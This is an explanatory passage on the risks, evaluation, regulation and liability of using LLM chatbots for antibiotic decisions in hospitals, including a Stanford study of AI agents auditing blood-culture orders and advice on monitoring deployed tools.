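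Poorer countries have the fewest specialists and often the least information to give a chatbot. Maguire and colleagues describe hospitals with paper records, unreliable power and no routine bacterial cultures. A chatbot there can still provide general medical knowledge, but staff cannot tell it which antibiotics work against local bacteria. Many of the safeguards that would catch its errors also depend on laboratory results.

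Langford, Branch-Elliman and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting the Disruption of the Infectious Diseases Workforce by Artificial Intelligence*, think that AI is unlikely to replace infection specialists and could strengthen their work. They borrow an argument from economists that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier. Software may predict which bacterium a patient has and which drugs will kill it, but someone must still weigh the patient's history, other illnesses and wishes.

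The division looked clearer in 2024 than it does now, because current LLMs recommend treatments as well as predict bacteria. Specialists have a stake in the conclusion, and Langford and colleagues openly urge professional societies to protect specialists' salaries. But their practical advice does not depend on this economic argument. They want specialists to choose which tasks need AI, set the thresholds at which it raises a warning, and test it before others rely on it.

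### Looking up a guideline

The risk of using a chatbot depends on the task. *Role of artificial intelligence in ICU therapeutic decision-making for severe infections* rates summarising guidelines as low-risk and suggesting a drug for a particular patient as high-risk. A useful way to rank tasks is by how many people who could recognise a mistake will see the answer before it affects the patient.

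A doctor who uses a chatbot to find a guideline passage can check the answer in seconds if the tool shows the original text, its date and a link. The most likely error is a real passage that does not fit the patient. For example, the Oxford system was asked nine questions that its guidelines did not cover and failed to recognise this for four of them. A hospital should therefore test such a tool with questions that the guideline cannot answer before introducing it. An outdated passage is harder for a doctor to notice, so whoever revises the guideline needs to update the chatbot's copy the same day.

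### Auditing past decisions

Stewardship teams review prescriptions and tests after doctors order them, and a chatbot could do some of this review. Maguire and colleagues report that staff using conventional stewardship software spent two to three hours a day going through alerts. A mistaken audit poses little immediate danger to patients, but doctors may receive unfair criticism, and the team may miss the decisions it most needs to correct.

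Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, tested this at Stanford on orders for blood cultures. Unnecessary cultures can lead to needless antibiotics if a sample is contaminated. An infection physician had judged the orders using the hospital's criteria. The researchers excluded doubtful orders and repeat orders placed within 48 hours, leaving 31 appropriate and 36 inappropriate.

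The study used two AI agents, which are LLMs set up to carry out a task within the record system. One, running on GPT-4o-mini, read every doctor's note from admission to the order and looked for a reason to take a culture. The other, running on the small reasoning model o1-mini, checked and corrected the first agent's work. The system counted an order as appropriate if any single note contained a valid reason.

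At first, the results depended on how the prompts were worded. When the researchers told the first agent that it was judging whether cultures were appropriate, it consistently sided with the doctors who had ordered them. When they told the second agent that the first might be prone to error, it overruled the first in nearly every case. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to ask only whether the patient met certain criteria for an unnamed test. The table shows the results with the new prompts, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

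| An order counts as appropriate if | Appropriate orders recognised | Inappropriate orders recognised |
|---|---|---|
| any note contains a valid reason | 24 of 31 (77%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| at least 10% of notes do | 22 of 31 (71%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| more than half of notes do | 0 of 31 (0%) | 35 of 36 (97%) |

Under the original rule, the agents judged 37 of the 67 orders correctly, one more than if they had called every order inappropriate. The main purpose of an audit is to find inappropriate orders, but the agents missed 23 of the 36 and wrongly faulted seven appropriate ones.

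The rule itself caused some of these errors. For illustration, suppose an agent wrongly finds a reason in 2% of notes and its errors are independent. A patient with five notes then has a 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% chance of at least one error, and a patient with 100 notes has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance. Some of the Stanford patients had nearly 500 notes. Requiring a reason in a majority of notes instead misses real reasons, probably because a fever that justifies a culture appears in only a few notes.

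Certain words also influenced the agents. Their explanations mentioned "sepsis" for 34% of the culture orders they called appropriate and 9% of the others. Doctors often write "sepsis" when they only suspect it, so an agent that treats the word as a diagnosis will approve too many cultures.

Both models were small and already old when the paper appeared, so newer systems may do much better. The correct answers also came from a single physician. The results still suggest how to check an audit tool. A specialist should reread a random sample of the orders the tool approved as well as those it faulted, because reviewing only the faulted ones would not reveal missed cases like the 23 in this study. The hospital should also test several wordings of the prompt before trusting the results of any one.

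Audit may work better when an LLM has a narrower task. WashU Medicine's *Researchers augment infection surveillance tool with AI* describes an LLM that strengthened an existing, partly automated system for counting hospital infections. The aim was to give infection-prevention staff more time for teaching and ward visits.

### Advising a specialist or a generalist

When a chatbot drafts advice for a specialist, the main risk is that it leaves out something important, especially if the specialist reads its summary instead of the chart. A tool can reduce this risk by linking each statement to the note it came from. The specialist can also examine the patient and form a view before opening the draft.

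Hospitals can track how much specialists change the chatbot's drafts. If they change almost nothing, the drafts may be excellent, or the specialists may have stopped reading them carefully. Adding a few invented cases whose drafts contain deliberate errors would show which is true without putting patients at risk.

Maguire and colleagues recommend that trained stewardship clinicians use and validate any such software before the rest of the hospital does, starting with lower-risk functions such as stewardship alerts. This order makes sense because the clinicians' corrections would also show which kinds of patients the tool fails for.

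A generalist who asks a chatbot directly may be unable to recognise its errors. The plan for cryptococcal meningitis looked thorough, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that advice outside the user's own expertise is particularly dangerous. Leaving the final decision to a doctor who asked because they did not know what to do is therefore a weak safeguard.

The checks have to come from outside the chatbot. The tool can withhold advice until someone has entered the patient's allergies, kidney function, pregnancy status and any catheters. A pharmacist can check the drug and dose, and the stewardship team can review the case the next day. The hospital can also list conditions that always require a call to a specialist, such as *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood, an infected artificial joint or a bacterium resistant to carbapenems. The laboratory should trigger the call whenever it can, because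 a call that depends on the chatbot identifying the condition won't happen if the chatbot misses it.

### Acting without supervision

An unsupervised system would prescribe, change or stop an antibiotic before anyone had reviewed the decision. Ordering software can block a drug the patient is known to be allergic to or an extreme dose, but it cannot easily detect that a needed operation was left out or that a prescription is unnecessary. A next-day review would come too late for a patient with sepsis. The infection studies compared chatbots' written advice with experts' or tested chatbots with a clinician in charge, so they provide no evidence that unsupervised use is safe.

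Some patients may already be acting on chatbot advice alone. Maguire and colleagues note that pharmacies in many poorer countries sell antibiotics over the counter, often despite laws against it. Someone there can describe a cough to a chatbot and buy the drug it names, and hospital rules would not prevent this.

### What regulators cover in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance, issued on 6 January and revised on 29 January, replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics thought the 2022 version imposed conditions that the law did not support.

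To be exempt, software must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

In the guidance's antibiotic example, a program recommends one antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It does not strictly meet the third criterion because it offers a single answer. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The National Law Review points out that FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This is a problem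 for antibiotics because specialists often disagree about the best drug. A developer could avoid this problem by listing several options in order of preference, which the third criterion allows.

Urgency also matters, because a doctor in a hurry cannot review the reasons for a recommendation. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm remains a medical device, but that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. A tool designed to choose the first antibiotic within the hour for the woman with the infected catheter would therefore probably need FDA oversight, while one that suggested narrower drugs two days later, with the guideline attached, might not.

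An FDA official said at the briefing that software using an LLM can meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. The guidance recommends that developers describe how they tested the software and that the software point out missing patient information, which would address one of the chatbots' main weaknesses. For a real review, the doctor needs to see the cited passage itself and not just a list of references, as GPT-4's false citation of the World Health Organization showed.

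A general chatbot can fall outside FDA's device rules because they depend on a product's intended use. Activity monitors, for example, measure the body but are not medical devices unless their makers intend or market them for a medical purpose. A company that sells a general chatbot can argue that it did not intend the product for choosing antibiotics. That argument is weaker when the company markets a version to hospitals and connects it to patients' charts. Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals does not qualify for the exemption, although FDA does not enforce the device rules against all such software.

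The FDA does not check the accuracy of software outside its device rules before doctors use it. A general chatbot or an exempt guideline tool can therefore be legal to use without having passed an official safety test.

European Union law also classifies software by the purpose its maker intends. Software intended to inform treatment decisions is a medical device, and an independent body normally has to assess it before sale. The EU AI Act adds requirements for AI in such devices, including record-keeping and human oversight, but these had not yet taken effect in December 2026. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also considers intended purpose. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use can therefore fall outside device rules in Europe too.

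Professional societies have not filled the gap in guidance on using chatbots for antibiotic decisions. A study group of the European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases (ESCMID) is preparing consensus statements on general-purpose LLMs and published its plan for them in July. The statements will cover principles, opportunities and limitations, according to ESCMID's *ESGAID Newsletter Jan 2026* (2026). In the US, the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA) has principles on generative AI, but they concern the society's own work, such as publications and presentations, and hold members accountable for its accuracy.

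### Who answers for an error

Schwartz and colleagues cite legal scholars who concluded that a US doctor can probably be held liable for harming a patient by following AI advice that departs from the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done. If a chatbot doesn't recommend removing the catheter and the doctor leaves it in, the doctor can't easily defend that decision by pointing to the chatbot.

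Under the same test, a doctor who rejects a chatbot's bad advice should face little legal risk, but one who rejects good advice may be liable if the resulting care was substandard. The saved advice would make the mistake easier to prove. Such cases could arise often, since the clinicians in Nairobi did not follow a lot of sound advice.

When doctors are judged by the standard of care, they have a reason to follow a chatbot only when it agrees with usual practice. For antibiotics, this may favour overtreatment, because a doctor who accepts a chatbot's suggestion of a narrower drug than colleagues normally use will have to explain the choice if the patient gets worse. Patients later harmed by resistance will never know which prescription contributed to it.

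Hospitals and developers also have responsibilities, although courts may divide them differently from country to country. Hospitals decide which tool to introduce, which guideline to load and what training to give, while developers control the model and the information users get about its limits. Giacobbe and colleagues call for clear accountability from development to clinical use. When a doctor privately consults a public chatbot, the hospital has not chosen the tool, the guideline or the training. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that entering identifiable patient information into one probably breaches confidentiality.

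Langford and colleagues want hospitals to set rules for when clinicians must disclose their use of AI, and to include AI's limitations in annual staff assessments. They also recommend explaining to patients, in their own languages, how AI may contribute to their care. To investigate an error, a hospital would need a record of the question, the answer, the model and guideline versions, and what the doctor did next.

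### What to monitor after introducing a tool

A hospital can use the Liverpool checklist or a similar standard to decide whether to introduce a tool, but the tool may change afterwards. Schwartz and colleagues note that companies update models without notice. A hospital should keep a private set of cases and rerun each one several times whenever the model, the prompt or the guideline changes. If the developer will not say when the model changes, the hospital should also run the cases on a fixed schedule.

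Those cases cannot show how staff use the tool, so specialists also need to read a random sample of real questions and answers. If 5% of answers are harmful, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Complaints are a poor substitute for this review, because a doctor who doesn't notice an omission will not report it. Before reading the chatbot's answer, reviewers should list what the patient needed, so that the answer doesn't influence the list.

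The sample would also show whether staff have begun using the tool for riskier tasks. Staff given a chatbot to find guideline passages may soon ask it questions such as "what should I give this patient?" The hospital then has to add the checks for that use or block it.

The hospital can track patients' deaths, readmissions, *Clostridioides difficile* infections and days of broad-spectrum treatment. It should look at these together, because a tool could reduce antibiotic use by leaving some infections untreated. Separate results for patients with kidney failure, children and people whose notes are in another language could reveal problems that don't show up in an average. A change after the tool is introduced may have another cause, such as a new laboratory test or a bad influenza season, so starting on some wards before others would give a fairer comparison.

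Langford and colleagues recommend a multidisciplinary steering committee. Before the tool goes live, the committee should decide what rate of harmful answers would make it withdraw the tool, and who can switch the tool off at night or at weekends. Staff also need to know what to do when the tool is unavailable, because those who have come to depend on it may no longer remember where to find the guideline.
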